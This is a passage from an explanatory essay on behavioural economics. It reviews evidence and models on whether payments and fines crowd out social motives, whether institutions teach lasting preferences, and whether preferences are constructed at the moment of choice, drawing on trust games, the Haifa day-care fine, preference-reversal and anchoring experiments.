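Bowles and Polanía-Reyes give three reasons why an incentive might make a motive less active. It may convey bad news about the person who imposed it, such as that she is greedy or distrustful. It may suggest that self-interest is acceptable in this situation (moral disengagement). Or it may make people feel controlled and lead them to resist (control aversion). Of the fifty experiments they reviewed, they judged that 29 per cent fitted the bad-news explanation, 49 per cent moral disengagement and 25 per cent control aversion, with some fitting more than one. Few researchers had designed their experiments to separate the three explanations, so these figures rest largely on the reviewers' interpretation.

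Their main example of bad news is a trust game that Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach ran with 238 German students. Each investor sent money and named the amount she wanted back. Some investors could also threaten a fixed fine if the trustee returned less. For a given amount sent, trustees returned less when the investor threatened the fine. They returned more when she could have threatened it but didn't than when she had no fine available. Trustees faced no fine in either of these last two cases, so the difference can't have come from their financial incentives. Only a third of the investors gave up the fine, and they earned 50 per cent more than those who threatened it.

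The threat did the most harm when the investor demanded most of the gains. Trustees whose investor had declined to use the fine returned 60 per cent of what they could have kept. Those under threat returned 22 per cent, and almost half of them returned nothing and paid the fine. When the demand left the trustee with at least half the gains, the threat made no significant difference. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes suggest that trustees were reacting more to an unfair demand than to distrust, but they recognise that a threat behind a modest demand may also reduce goodwill, with the loss hidden by the money the threat gets out of selfish trustees. A selfish trustee will return $3 to avoid a $4 fine, but he won't return $10 to avoid it.

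Bad news about the investor can't explain every such result. When Daniel Houser and colleagues ran a similar game with 532 American students, they assigned some of the fines themselves. Fines that were small compared with the amount demanded reduced what trustees returned, even when the investor had not chosen them. The researchers thought trustees saw the fine as the price of being selfish and felt excused once they had paid it, an example of moral disengagement.

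Better evidence for moral disengagement comes from a study of fifteen societies, because the researchers could see which characteristics predicted generosity. Participants first played an ordinary dictator game and later one in which an onlooker could pay to fine the giver. Gifts rose significantly in only two societies and fell significantly in four, although the threat of a fine should have made givers more generous. In the ordinary game, Muslims and Christians gave 23 per cent more than people who belonged to no world religion. That difference shrank to 7 per cent of its former size when the onlooker was present, while a giver's economic need, measured by the number of children, mattered much more. It looks as if the fine turned a moral decision into a financial one. However, everyone played the game with the onlooker last, so some of the change may have come from experience or fatigue.

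To study control aversion, Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld had Swiss students play employers and workers. An employer could set a minimum level of output or leave the choice to the worker. Workers produced less when the employer set a minimum, and more than half of them produced exactly that minimum. When the minimum was low, employers who imposed it earned half as much as those who didn't. Most workers said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust, so they were partly reacting to bad news about what the employer thought of them. A later experiment found no such reaction when workers imposed the controls themselves.

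Bad news is a less likely explanation for the behaviour of young children. Children under two eagerly helped an adult reach an object, but their rate of helping fell by 40 per cent after the experimenters rewarded them with a toy. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes think the toy made helping feel like obedience, though a child who had come to expect a toy might have been disappointed not to get another.

### What a planner can achieve

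If incentives change motives, a planner cannot achieve some outcomes that seem feasible. The council cannot get a contribution of 4 with a subsidy of 1, because the villager no longer cares enough to contribute that much once there is a subsidy. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes therefore argue that a planner should compare only outcomes that people would still choose after the incentive has affected their motives.

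Crowding-out does not imply that governments should rely less on payment, although Titmuss drew that conclusion. Suppose that crowding-out is categorical and the council needs 4 units from the villager to keep the path open. It must now pay her 2.5 per unit, since 1 + 2.5 + 0.5 = 4, at a total cost of 10 instead of the 4 it had expected. It should either pay her much more than it planned or pay nothing and accept 3 units. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes compare the council to a doctor who finds that a drug is weaker than he thought and may reasonably raise the dose or stop the treatment. If categorical crowding-out is moderate and each further unit of the public good is worth less than the last, a planner who ignores the crowding-out will pay too little. Her subsidy leaves less of the public good than she expected, so an additional unit is worth more, while an extra dollar still buys as much work.

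In *The Devil is in the Details*, an essay on Bowles's book *The Moral Economy*, Kranton (2017) connects this to the Lucas critique, which Bowles extends from people's expectations to their preferences. The model shows why past data may not help predict a subsidy's effect. A council that has never paid anyone can learn from its records that φ and λ₀ add up to 3, but it can't learn λ_c or λ_m, because these matter only once there is a subsidy. An economist who treats the villager's caring as a deep parameter will forecast 4 no matter how many years of records he has.

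The λs might serve as deep parameters in its place if they were the same everywhere. Kranton doubts that economists can find such a general rule, because the effect of an incentive depends on local norms, identities and institutions. Bowles had suggested that a day-care centre could make a fine for lateness less offensive by having a council of parents announce it and by publicly rewarding punctual parents at the annual party. Kranton asks whether the centre has such a council or party, and whether parents there would tolerate public shaming.

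Some of the evidence that Bowles and Polanía-Reyes cite supports her. When investors in a trust game could punish trustees who betrayed them, more Saudis trusted their partners but fewer Americans did. Wording may matter as well. In a later Swiss poll, gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance*, 71 per cent agreed that the region with the repository should receive a reward, provided it was not excessive. This suggests that the Swiss do not object to compensation as such. It is consistent with the 1993 survey, because approving of a reward for a region is different from accepting money to live near the waste.

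Kranton also thinks that economists have been too quick to assume that preferences change. She would start by assuming that people have fixed social preferences and learn something from the incentive. Blood donors who are offered a payment might conclude that their donation is less valuable to society than they had thought, and so give less even though they care as much as before. To tell the two explanations apart, she wants researchers to ask participants about their beliefs and attitudes, and to supplement experiments with surveys, interviews and fieldwork.

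If λ_c and λ_m vary between villages, the council may have to try a subsidy to find out what they are. This carries little risk if the effect on the villager's caring ends when the payments stop.

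## The view that institutions teach lasting preferences

A trial subsidy is riskier if people learn preferences from it. In his 1998 survey, Bowles compared acquiring a preference to acquiring an accent. People pick up an accent from those around them, often without meaning to, and many keep it after they move away. If values work the same way, years of being paid to repair the path could permanently change how much a villager cares about the village.

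Bowles drew on the linguist William Labov, who studied how speech was changing in Philadelphia. Labov concluded that people learn their basic way of speaking from friends and rivals, not from teachers or radio announcers. Bowles thought everyday dealings with other people shape values at least as much as deliberate teaching does. On this view, economic institutions matter because they affect whom people meet, what tasks they do and which behaviour is rewarded.

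An institution can change behaviour without teaching anyone a preference. A clerk who obeys her manager to keep her job is responding to an incentive. If she also begins to value obedience in her children, she has acquired what Bowles calls a preference, because it helps explain what she does at home, where the manager has no power over her. Bowles wrote that preferences learned in one set of circumstances become "generalized reasons for behavior". People may come to like whatever they encounter often, or they may apply a strategy that succeeded at work to the rest of their lives. They may also change their values to fit what they do, which the psychologist Leon Festinger called dissonance reduction. In Festinger's example, a factory worker becomes a foreman, starts giving orders, and soon adopts the opinions of the other foremen.

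### Five channels

Bowles identified five ways that markets and other economic institutions could affect preferences. He thought most were plausible but warned that few had evidence that would convince a confirmed sceptic.

One is framing: people may choose differently from the same options when a market presents them. A citizen may regard treatment at a tax-funded clinic as her right, but weigh it against a holiday if she has to buy it. In Rwanda, landholders had a customary duty to share inherited land with relatives who had too little, but not land they had bought. Framing alone fits the situational view, since a market may only bring out existing self-interest. Bowles suggested that people might keep making the same choices after the frame was gone, but knew of no evidence that they did.

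Rewards can also reduce people's intrinsic motivation, as in Deci's puzzle experiments. In a field experiment with 1,261 potential blood donors in Kansas City and Denver, William Upton found that people with a strong record of giving were much less likely to give if he offered them money. Bowles did not see such results as an argument against markets in particular, because close supervision and deadlines seem to have similar effects, and the wide choice that markets offer may strengthen people's sense of control.

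The third channel is the evolution of norms. Bowles asked when "nice traits", such as a readiness to cooperate, would spread through a population. Suppose helping a partner costs 1 and gives the partner 3, and 30 per cent of people always help. If people meet at random, a helper gets 3 × 0.3 − 1 = −0.1 on average and everyone else gets 0.9, so helping tends to die out. Now suppose half of all meetings are with one's own type and the rest are random. Helpers then meet other helpers 65 per cent of the time and get 0.95, while the others meet helpers 15 per cent of the time and get 0.45. Nice traits also do better when people meet repeatedly or know each other's reputations. Bowles argued that markets weaken these conditions because strangers can trade once and never meet again. He called this a conjecture and said a proper test would have to compare whole societies.

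His best evidence concerns the tasks people perform at work. The sociologist Melvin Kohn and his colleagues studied employees in several countries over three decades. In surveys of men in the United States, Japan and Poland, those who made their own decisions at work also placed more value on self-direction in raising children and in their leisure. Independent-minded people may choose such jobs, so Kohn's group followed some workers over time to estimate the influence in each direction, and found that job and personality affected each other. Robert Karasek reached a similar conclusion in Sweden, where many employers redesigned jobs between 1968 and 1974. Workers whose jobs became more passive also became more passive in their leisure and in politics.

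Finally, economic life can change how a society brings up its children. Herbert Barry, Irvin Child and Margaret Bacon compared 79 mostly non-literate societies and found that they could predict fairly accurately from its economy whether a society trained children to comply or to assert themselves. Hunter-gatherers tended to encourage independence, while more stratified farming societies tended to encourage obedience. Markets played little part in most of these societies. Bowles thought that the spread of markets affected upbringing most by making mass schooling necessary, which moved part of the job from families to specialists.

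### How a subsidy can make civic people look rare

A council cannot tell from these channels how much a subsidy will change people's values. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes present a model by Bowles and the economist Sung-Ha Hwang for calculating this change under stated assumptions. In the model, a share p of the population is civic and contributes to a public good at a personal cost g. The rest are self-interested and contribute nothing. Contributors receive a subsidy s, smaller than g.

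From time to time, people reconsider which type to be. They tend to copy the type that earns more and the type that seems more common. Schools, families and religious organisations also turn a fraction γ of the self-interested into civic people in each period. The number of copies that each civic person (C) and each self-interested person (H) leaves in the next period is

r_C = r₀ + α(p̃ − 1/2) + (1 − α)[β(s − g) + γ(1 − p)/p]

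r_H = r₀ + α(1/2 − p̃) + (1 − α)[β(g − s) − γ].

Here r₀ covers influences common to both types, α is the weight of conformity, and β is how strongly people respond to payoffs. The civic share that people perceive is p̃, which may differ from the true share:

p̃ = p(1 + 1{s>0}Λ_c + sΛ_m).

Λ_c is the effect of having any subsidy and Λ_m is the effect of its size, as with λ_c and λ_m in the situational model. Both are zero or negative. Observers may think that a neighbour repaired the path for the money, an explanation that is more convincing when the subsidy is large, or they may assume that everyone acts out of self-interest once there is an incentive, however small.

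The civic share stops changing when both types leave the same number of copies. Setting r_C equal to r_H gives

(p̃ − 1/2)α/(1 − α) = β(g − s) − γ/(2p).

The left side is the advantage civic people get from seeming common, which is negative if they seem to be a minority. The right side is the disadvantage they face from contributing, minus the help they get from socialisation.

With α = 0.2, β = 1, g = 0.3, γ = 0.3 and no subsidy, people perceive the civic share accurately and it settles at 0.50, where both sides are zero. A subsidy of 0.02 makes being civic a little cheaper, which raises the share to about 0.57 if people still perceive it accurately. But if the subsidy makes civic people seem 20 per cent rarer (Λ_c = −0.2), the share falls to about 0.49. People then perceive it as 0.39, and the pressure to conform to self-interest outweighs the lower cost of contributing.

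With the same misperception, a subsidy of 0.025 would leave the share at exactly 0.50. A larger subsidy can overcome this effect, as in the situational model. A subsidy of 0.05 would raise the share to about 0.58, whereas with accurate perception the same subsidy would eventually make everyone civic. Crowding-out is also greater where more people are civic to begin with, since there are more of them for others to misjudge. A subsidy therefore achieves less in a society that already teaches civic values well.

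What happens after the council withdraws the subsidy depends on how strongly people conform. With these figures, the share of civic people drifts back to 0.50, at a speed that depends on how often people reconsider their type. If conformity instead has a weight of a third, there are two stable outcomes without a subsidy, one in which half the village is civic and one in which everyone is. If a village where everyone is civic then introduces a subsidy of 0.02, and this makes civic people seem 30 per cent rarer, their share will fall to about 0.38. When the subsidy ends, the share will climb back only to 0.50, so the village will have permanently lost half its civic people.

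### Parents, esteem and accurate judgement

Hwang and Bowles (2017) give a more reassuring answer in *Incentives, Socialization, and Civic Preferences*. Their model assumes that people admire those they believe to be civic, so some self-interested people contribute to look civic if the cost is low enough. Like Bénabou and Tirole, they find that a subsidy makes contributing a weaker sign of good character, because more self-interested people then contribute. They call this behavioural crowding-out and treat it as a response to the situation. They also describe cultural crowding-out, in which parents have less reason to raise civic children if being civic earns less esteem than before.

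Suppose that half the population is civic, that costs of contributing are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and that being recognised as civic with certainty is worth 1. Without a subsidy, self-interested people contribute if it costs them less than about 0.73, and observers think a contributor has a 73 per cent chance of being civic. A subsidy of 0.2 raises the cut-off to 0.89 and lowers that chance to 69 per cent. For a parent, the expected material disadvantage of raising a civic child falls by about 0.18, while the expected advantage in esteem falls by about 0.08. Cultural crowding-out therefore removes nearly half of the subsidy's effect on parents, but the subsidy still makes a civic upbringing more attractive.

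Hwang and Bowles proved that in this model the subsidy can never do net harm. If contributors lost more in esteem than they gained from the subsidy, fewer self-interested people would contribute. A contributor would then be more likely to be civic, so observers would esteem her more, which contradicts the assumption that she lost esteem. This argument works only because observers judge correctly how likely a contributor is to be civic. In the earlier model, a subsidy can lead people to underestimate how many of their neighbours are civic, and that error can make the subsidy backfire. Researchers could look for the error by comparing the share of civic people in a community with its members' estimates of that share.

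### Parents who pass on their own values

In Hwang and Bowles's model, parents want whatever will leave their child better off by the child's own reckoning. The economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier assume instead that parents judge their children's lives by the parents' own values. In their model, published in 2000 and 2001 and restated in *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission* (Bisin and Verdier 2023), a parent makes an effort τ to pass on her own trait, which succeeds with probability τ. If it fails, the child copies an adult chosen at random, who may have the same trait. If a share p of adults are civic, a civic parent's child grows up civic with probability τ + (1 − τ)p.

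If each type's effort were fixed, the type that tried harder would eventually take over. But effort is costly, and a parent whose values are common can leave much of the teaching to her neighbours. When the cost of effort is τ²/2, parents choose

τ_C = (1 − p)D_C and τ_H = pD_H,

where D_C is how much a civic parent minds having a self-interested child, and D_H is how much a self-interested parent minds having a civic one. The civic share settles at D_C/(D_C + D_H).

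If D_C is 0.6 and D_H is 0.3, this share is two-thirds, and both types of parent make an effort of 0.2. If the civic share reached 90 per cent, civic parents would cut their effort to 0.06 and self-interested parents would raise theirs to 0.27, so the share would fall back towards two-thirds. The population stays mixed because parents of each type make more effort when their type is rarer.

Conformity has the opposite effect, since it helps whichever type already seems common. Suppose a subsidy makes civic people seem 20 per cent rarer and changes nothing else. In Hwang and Bowles's copying model, the civic share would fall. In Bisin and Verdier's model, civic parents would try harder to pass on their values and self-interested parents would try less hard, so the civic share would rise from 67 to 83 per cent. The models also differ on what would happen if schools and other public bodies stopped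 teaching civic values. With the copying model's original figures, civic people would die out, while in Bisin and Verdier's model families alone could keep both types going.

Bowles's survey contains some evidence for conformity. The anthropologist Robert Edgerton found that herders valued independence more than farmers did. But farmers in a mainly herding tribe valued it almost twice as much as farmers in mainly farming tribes, so people seem to have learned from the tribe as well as from their own work. Ethnic groups also keep distinctive tastes in food, even though children's tastes are only weakly related to their parents'. Neither finding concerns civic values, which parents may try harder to pass on than tastes in food. Bisin and Verdier have also studied versions of their model in which parents try harder when their values are common, and in those versions the population moves towards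 uniformity.

### What would show that people have learned a preference

To support the situational view, an experiment need only show that an incentive changes how much people's social motives affect their behaviour while the incentive is in force. The learning view also requires the change to outlast the incentive and to appear in settings where the incentive never applied. Bowles had more evidence that such changes spread to other settings than that they lasted. In an experiment by Paul Breer and Edwin Locke, a few hours of performing particular tasks changed people's opinions on apparently unrelated subjects, including the proper relation between the individual and society. The employees Kohn studied took the values of their workplace home. But most still had jobs, and Bowles admitted that nobody knew how long such values would last once people left the environment where they had learned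 them.

A study of bicycle messengers by Stephen Burks and colleagues bears more directly on incentives. The researchers had 252 Swiss and American messengers play a game in which one player decides whether to cooperate and the other, after seeing that choice, decides whether to return the favour. Messengers whose firms paid by performance were 12 to 15 per cent more likely to take advantage of a cooperative partner. That figure comes from a subsample chosen to reduce the chance that selfish people had sought out such firms. The second player already knows what her partner has done, so mistaken expectations about the partner cannot explain the result. But she may have learned at work that most people look after themselves, and decided that there was nothing wrong with doing the same.

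An effect that outlasts the incentive would not by itself show that preferences had changed either, since a loss of Becker's social capital or a belief drawn from a reward could also persist. Age might help to distinguish the explanations. If people acquire values as they do accents, most easily when young, an institution should change the values of those who grew up under it more than those of people who first encountered it as adults. However, Stigler and Becker also expected older people to adapt less.

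Historical evidence rarely shows clearly whether institutions change values, because values affect institutions too. Bowles (2011), in *A cultural-institutional market failure*, modelled a society in which markets erode civic virtue and people with less virtue rely more on markets, since markets work better than the alternatives among the self-interested. A researcher who found less virtue where markets were larger could not tell from that alone whether the larger markets or the lack of virtue came first. The model also implies that people will use markets too much, even if each of them picks the cheapest way to do business, because nobody considers how their own contracts affect everyone else's virtue.

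Laboratory experiments avoid this problem but are too short to follow slow learning. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes found several in which people cooperated less after an incentive ended, but acknowledged that no experiment had yet tested whether incentives change preferences in the way Hwang and Bowles's model describes.

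## The view that preferences are constructed when people choose

The accounts so far assume that the villager cared about the path to some definite degree before the council offered her a subsidy. Some psychologists doubt that people usually have preferences this definite. They think people often work out what they want only when they have to choose or name a price, and that the answer depends on how they are asked. If so, the 2 in the villager's calculation would be her answer to one question, and the council asked her a different one when it offered money.

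Few researchers think that people construct their preferences every time they choose. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, place most researchers between this view and the economist's assumption that preferences already exist. In the middle position, people construct preferences when they are new to a kind of choice.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

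A safe bet offers a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. A long shot offers a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. On average they pay almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94.

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 male students to choose between a safe bet and a long shot in several pairs. About an hour later they showed the students each bet alone and asked them to imagine owning a ticket to play it and name the lowest price at which they would sell. The students chose the safe bet about half the time. But 127 of them, or 73 per cent, put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. If a student has one underlying value for each bet, he should want more money for the bet he would rather play.

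Carelessness does not explain this, because careless students would also have made the opposite mistake of choosing the long shot but pricing the safe bet higher, and most never did. The students were not indifferent between the bets either, since they rated their preferences as equally strong whether or not they reversed them.

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people use different methods to price a bet and to choose between bets. To set a price, people start from the amount they could win and reduce it to allow for everything else, but not by enough. A student might start at $16 for the long shot and take off 60 per cent to get $6.40, then start at $4 for the safe bet and take off 5 per cent to get $3.80. (These percentages are invented.) When he chooses, he can compare the two bets directly, and he notices that the safe bet almost always wins.

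A second experiment with 49 pairs of bets supported this explanation. Students offered higher prices for bets with larger prizes, but the size of the prize had no effect on which bet they chose. Larger possible losses affected their choices but not their prices. Reversals were less common here, partly because Lichtenstein and Slovic asked for buying prices, and people overprice long shots less when they are buying.

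In a third experiment, 14 students played for real money on a roulette wheel, after making each choice and setting each price three times. Six of them set a higher price on the long shot every time they chose the safe bet, and another five did so sometimes. In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, one student had chosen a safe bet over a long shot three times, but his final prices were 400 points for the safe bet and 550 for the long shot. An experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550, let him swap it for the safe bet he preferred, and buy that back for 400. This would leave him 150 points poorer with neither bet, and the experimenter could start again. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed eleven of the students and urged them to remove the inconsistency. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after hearing about this trick, and two refused.

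Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, reported experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They recognised that the psychologists' results, taken at face value, would mean that market behaviour rests on principles quite unlike the ones economists accept. They changed the procedure in several ways and paid some participants according to their decisions, but people still reversed their preferences. Reversals even seemed more common with real money, although later researchers have questioned the measure behind that comparison.

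### Arbitrary prices that rise and fall sensibly

A preference reversal shows that two ways of asking about a bet can produce different answers, but bets are complicated. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six ordinary products, including a cordless keyboard. They asked the students whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that a random device might make either answer binding.

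The digits had a large effect on the students' offers, though they have nothing to do with keyboards. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average for the keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Psychologists call such a starting number an anchor. The students were much more consistent about relative values, and over 95 per cent offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball.

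Ariely and colleagues explained this by assuming that a buyer has a range of acceptable prices rather than an exact figure. Suppose she would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for an average wine and between $10 and $50 for a rare one, and her number is 25. Since $25 falls within her range for the average wine, she could say yes or no to it at that price. If she says yes, she also decides that the rare wine is worth more than $25, and she keeps her later answers consistent with this one. The term "coherent arbitrariness" describes this pattern of an arbitrary first answer followed by answers that are consistent with it.

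People may misjudge how much they will enjoy a keyboard, so the researchers also used an unpleasant high-pitched noise, which students could sample in full. After hearing it, 90 students turned three digits of their social security numbers into a price, said whether they would listen again for that amount, and then named the lowest payment they would accept for different lengths of noise. Students with high numbers asked for $5.76 on average, compared with $3.55 for those with low numbers.

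The students' first prices for listening to the noise depended little on how long it lasted. Those who began with ten minutes asked for $5.16, and those who began with 100 seconds asked for $3.78. When the length changed, each student adjusted sharply. Those who had started with 100 seconds wanted $7.15 for ten minutes, and those who had started with ten minutes wanted only $2.01 for 100 seconds. In either group, an economist would see people demanding more money for more noise, as if they had a fixed dislike of it. But Becker pointed out in 1962 that even consumers who chose at random from what they could afford would buy less of a good when its price rose. An orderly response to prices is therefore weak evidence of a stable taste.

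Students might have treated the anchor as information, for example about whether the noise could harm their hearing. To test this, Ariely and colleagues gave 44 students three different noises with anchors of 10, 50 and 90 cents, in rising or falling order. If the anchors were information, the order should not have mattered by the end. But the students who started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents for the last noise, although its anchor was only 10 cents. Those who started at 10 cents and had just seen the 90-cent anchor asked for 45 cents.

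One result suggests that the students did have a settled preference of some kind. At the end of the experiment with the longer noises, they ranked the noise against ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or dropping an ice cream. The anchor did not affect its rank. The students may have known well how much they disliked the noise and had trouble only putting a dollar value on it. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec made a stronger claim in a later paper, *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*. They reported three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after trying a sample of it.

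### What happened when others tried it

Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) describes a Swedish experiment that found an effect for five of six products, and an American one by Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis that found no effect for any of six. In the American experiment, people with the highest numbers offered slightly less than those with the lowest. Maniadis, Tufano and List failed to reproduce the effect on payments for unpleasant experiences.

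Yoon and colleagues ran three experiments with just over 400 students and found a smaller effect each time. In the first, students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered $48 for a keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $37. When they combined the studies, the average correlation between the anchor and the price was 0.27, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 for the products in the original experiment. Whether the number came from a social security card or a shuffled deck made no detectable difference, nor did asking students to recall first what they had paid for similar things. The effect was stronger when the anchors covered more of the range of prices people would pay, but this explained only a little of the gap between their results and those of Fudenberg's team.

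The largest review covers anchoring in general, including guesses about facts. Schley and Weingarten, in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, combined 2,601 estimates and found that high anchors raised people's answers by about 0.8 standard deviations compared with low ones, a large effect. They found signs of a smaller effect, or none, when the anchor was a random number and when people had a financial reason to answer carefully. The keyboard experiment met both conditions. The evidence on financial incentives is not settled, because *50 Years of Anchoring*, a preprint of the review, also reports a preregistered study of 1,968 people in which incentives did not reduce the effect.

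Unlike a random anchor, a realistic one can give people useful information. Brzozowicz's *The Robustness of the Anchoring Effect in Valuation Tasks* reports four experiments with a cosmetic product. Only the real price of a similar product changed what people would pay, and only when the question was hypothetical. Someone who learns that a rival cream costs $30 has a good reason to offer more for this one, even if her tastes haven't changed. Random anchors are better evidence that preferences are constructed. They probably affect what people offer for products they rarely buy, but by much less than the gap between $16 and $56 suggests.

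### Discovering a preference or settling on one

Plott later gave a different explanation of the reversals he had failed to remove. Under his discovered-preference hypothesis, people have consistent preferences but must learn how to act on them. Their choices become stable after practice, feedback and real stakes. On this view, an experimenter who studies only people's first choices will mistake inexperience for a lack of preferences.

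Some evidence supports him. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, tested how incentives, repetition and feedback affect reversals in markets and in individual decisions, and Collins and James (2015) credit these factors with making reversals less common. Familiarity with gambling is apparently not enough, since Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also found reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas. But casino patrons learn little about how to price a bet, because they rarely have to sell one.

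It is harder to show that people whose choices have settled down have discovered what they value. Ariely and colleagues pointed out that the bidders in Grether and Cox's auctions had adjusted their bids in response to the market price, which depended on what other people bid. In their own auction, 53 students in small groups competed to be paid for listening to the noise. Bids within each group drew closer together over nine rounds, as Plott would expect. But the groups that had started with an anchor of 10 cents ended up far from those that had started with a dollar, with average bids of 67 cents and $2.11 for a minute of noise. If the students had been discovering what the noise was worth to them, the two sets of groups should have moved towards each other.

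This is the right kind of test because it separates agreement from discovery. But nine rounds give people little time to learn, and the failed replication by Maniadis, Tufano and List makes any result about anchors and unpleasant noises less secure. A longer version with familiar goods would be more informative.

### Predicting how people construct

If people construct preferences in regular ways, forecasters may not need those preferences to exist beforehand. Lichtenstein and Slovic correctly predicted that people would choose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot, and Collins and James model such reversals by combining the way people are asked to respond with randomness in their choices. Anchoring also follows a rough rule. Yoon and colleagues estimate that when the first number people are given is $20 higher, they offer about $4.60 more. A rule like this could serve as a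 deep parameter, as long as it stayed the same when the policy changed.

So far it does not seem stable enough. Fudenberg's team found an effect close to zero with a very similar procedure, and nobody has fully explained why. Even a reliable rule would solve only half of the problem Bowles raised. The council could predict that the villager will ask for $15 an hour after one question and $20 after another, but it would still not know which figure to use to judge whether the subsidy has made her better off.

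### Motives called up and motives made

This view is easily confused with the view that incentives change which motives are active, because both predict that behaviour will change with the situation. Hoff and Stiglitz (2015), in *Striving for Balance in Economics*, illustrate the second view with a man called Fred, who has a scrupulously honest character and a less honest one. Different cues bring out one or the other. Both characters exist before the cue, so an observer who saw Fred in enough situations could learn what he is like in each. If preferences are constructed, Fred may have no preference for a cue to bring out until he has to decide.

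Many findings fit either idea. People behave differently when an experimenter renames a game, for instance, but the new name could have activated an old motive or helped to create a new one. It is more informative to test whether an effect outlasts its cue, because a cue that only activates a motive should have no effect once it ends. In the experiments on noise, the first anchor still affected people's answers after the researchers had replaced it with others, because people used their own first answer as a guide to later ones.

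This could also make a constructed preference look like one that an institution has taught. Suppose the villager had never put a price on her work on the path until the council offered her $5 an hour. She may still think of it as $5 work after the payments stop. A single offer could be enough to cause this, without years of payment wearing away her concern for the village.

The case for construction is strongest when people have to put a money value on something they rarely or never trade, such as a public good. Yoon and colleagues cite a study in which researchers first asked people whether they would pay a certain amount to save 50,000 seabirds from oil spills. The higher that amount, the more people then said they were willing to pay. Few of the Swiss residents whom Frey and Oberholzer-Gee asked about nuclear waste can have had a price in mind for living near a repository, so some may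 have formed their view during the interview.

The case for existing preferences is strongest when people compare similar things or make a choice often enough to learn from the results. Nearly all the business students preferred the keyboard to the trackball, whatever their social security numbers. If people's measured preferences also stay much the same for years, they probably don't make them up afresh each time. A villager who has repaired the path every spring for twenty years knows how tired the work makes her and how much she uses the path. She probably has a fairly settled idea of how much work she is willing to do, but she may have no settled idea of what she should be paid for it.

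## Does paying people weaken their motives, and how reliably?

Much of the worry about payments and fines comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), which tested a fine for parents who collected their children late from private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. It found that the fine made lateness more common.

### The day-care fine

In 1998, Gneezy and Rustichini studied late pickups at ten day-care centres. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parents had not come. The researchers counted late arrivals for four weeks, then introduced a fine at six centres chosen at random. A notice told parents that they would pay 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child if they came more than ten minutes late. The money went to the centre's owner, not to the teacher. At the time, a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and the fine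 for illegal parking was 75 shekels. After twelve weeks, the six centres cancelled the late fine without giving a reason, and the count continued for another four weeks.

The six centres averaged 8 late arrivals a week before the fine, about 12 in the first four weeks of the fine, and 18.5 in the next eight. In the four weeks after the fine ended, the average was 18.7. At the four centres that never had a fine, the average fell gradually from 10 to about 8. Lateness rose at all six centres that introduced the fine and was still well above its original level when the study ended, so chance is an unlikely explanation even with so few centres.

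Gneezy and Rustichini's main explanation is that parents learned from the fine how the owner would treat lateness, so it does not require anyone's motives to weaken. The parents' contract gave the closing time but did not mention lateness, so parents had to guess what would happen if they were late too often. In the researchers' model, severe owners can expel a child, while mild ones can only impose a fine. Parents do not know which kind they have, so they keep their lateness just low enough that neither kind would act. An owner who introduces a fine reveals that she is mild. If the extra time is worth more to parents than the fine, they then come late as often as they like. They continue after she withdraws the fine because they still believe she is mild.

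Gneezy and Rustichini also considered an explanation based on social norms. Parents may have seen the teacher's waiting as a favour they should not abuse, and the fine may have turned it into a service they could buy. This explains why lateness rose, but not why it stayed high once parents could no longer pay to be late. To explain that, they had to add a further norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity". They concluded that their data could not rule out either explanation. The study is good evidence that a small fine can backfire, but much weaker evidence that the fine made parents care less about the teachers.

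### Later tests of small fines and payments

In 2020, researchers turned the day-care study into a written scenario and asked people on MTurk, an online marketplace for small tasks, how they would behave. They ran a similar survey about reporting income for tax. In both, people said they would break the rules less often when there was a fine, and they returned to their original answers when the researchers removed it. Few seemed to care less about their social obligations. But the respondents weren't really collecting a child or facing a teacher, so their answers may be a poor guide to what parents would do.

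Lateness also fell under a real fine in Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, which began fining late parents at its 32 municipal children's centres in January 2013. *La construction d’une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) reports that late pickups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town had involved parents in designing the fine and justified it by the trouble lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and in extreme cases the town could exclude the child. The threat of exclusion matters for Gneezy and Rustichini's model, because it meant parents could not conclude that a fine was the worst that could happen. However, Deschamps and Pénin compared the town only with itself a year earlier, so they can't tell which feature made the difference or whether lateness would have fallen anyway.

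Others have had more success reproducing Gneezy and Rustichini's finding that small rewards can make people perform worse. In one of their experiments, students who earned a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer on an IQ test did worse than students who earned nothing for correct answers. In another, pupils collected donations for charity. In *Comparing the effects of non-monetary incentives and monetary incentives on prosocial behavior*, Asulin, Heller and Munichor (2024) repeated the donation experiment with 245 pairs of high school students. They offered some pairs 1 per cent of what they collected and others 10 per cent, and told them that the researchers, not the charity, would pay. Students offered 1 per cent collected less than students offered nothing. Students who instead got public recognition and heard more about why the task was important collected the most.

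### What the meta-analyses measure

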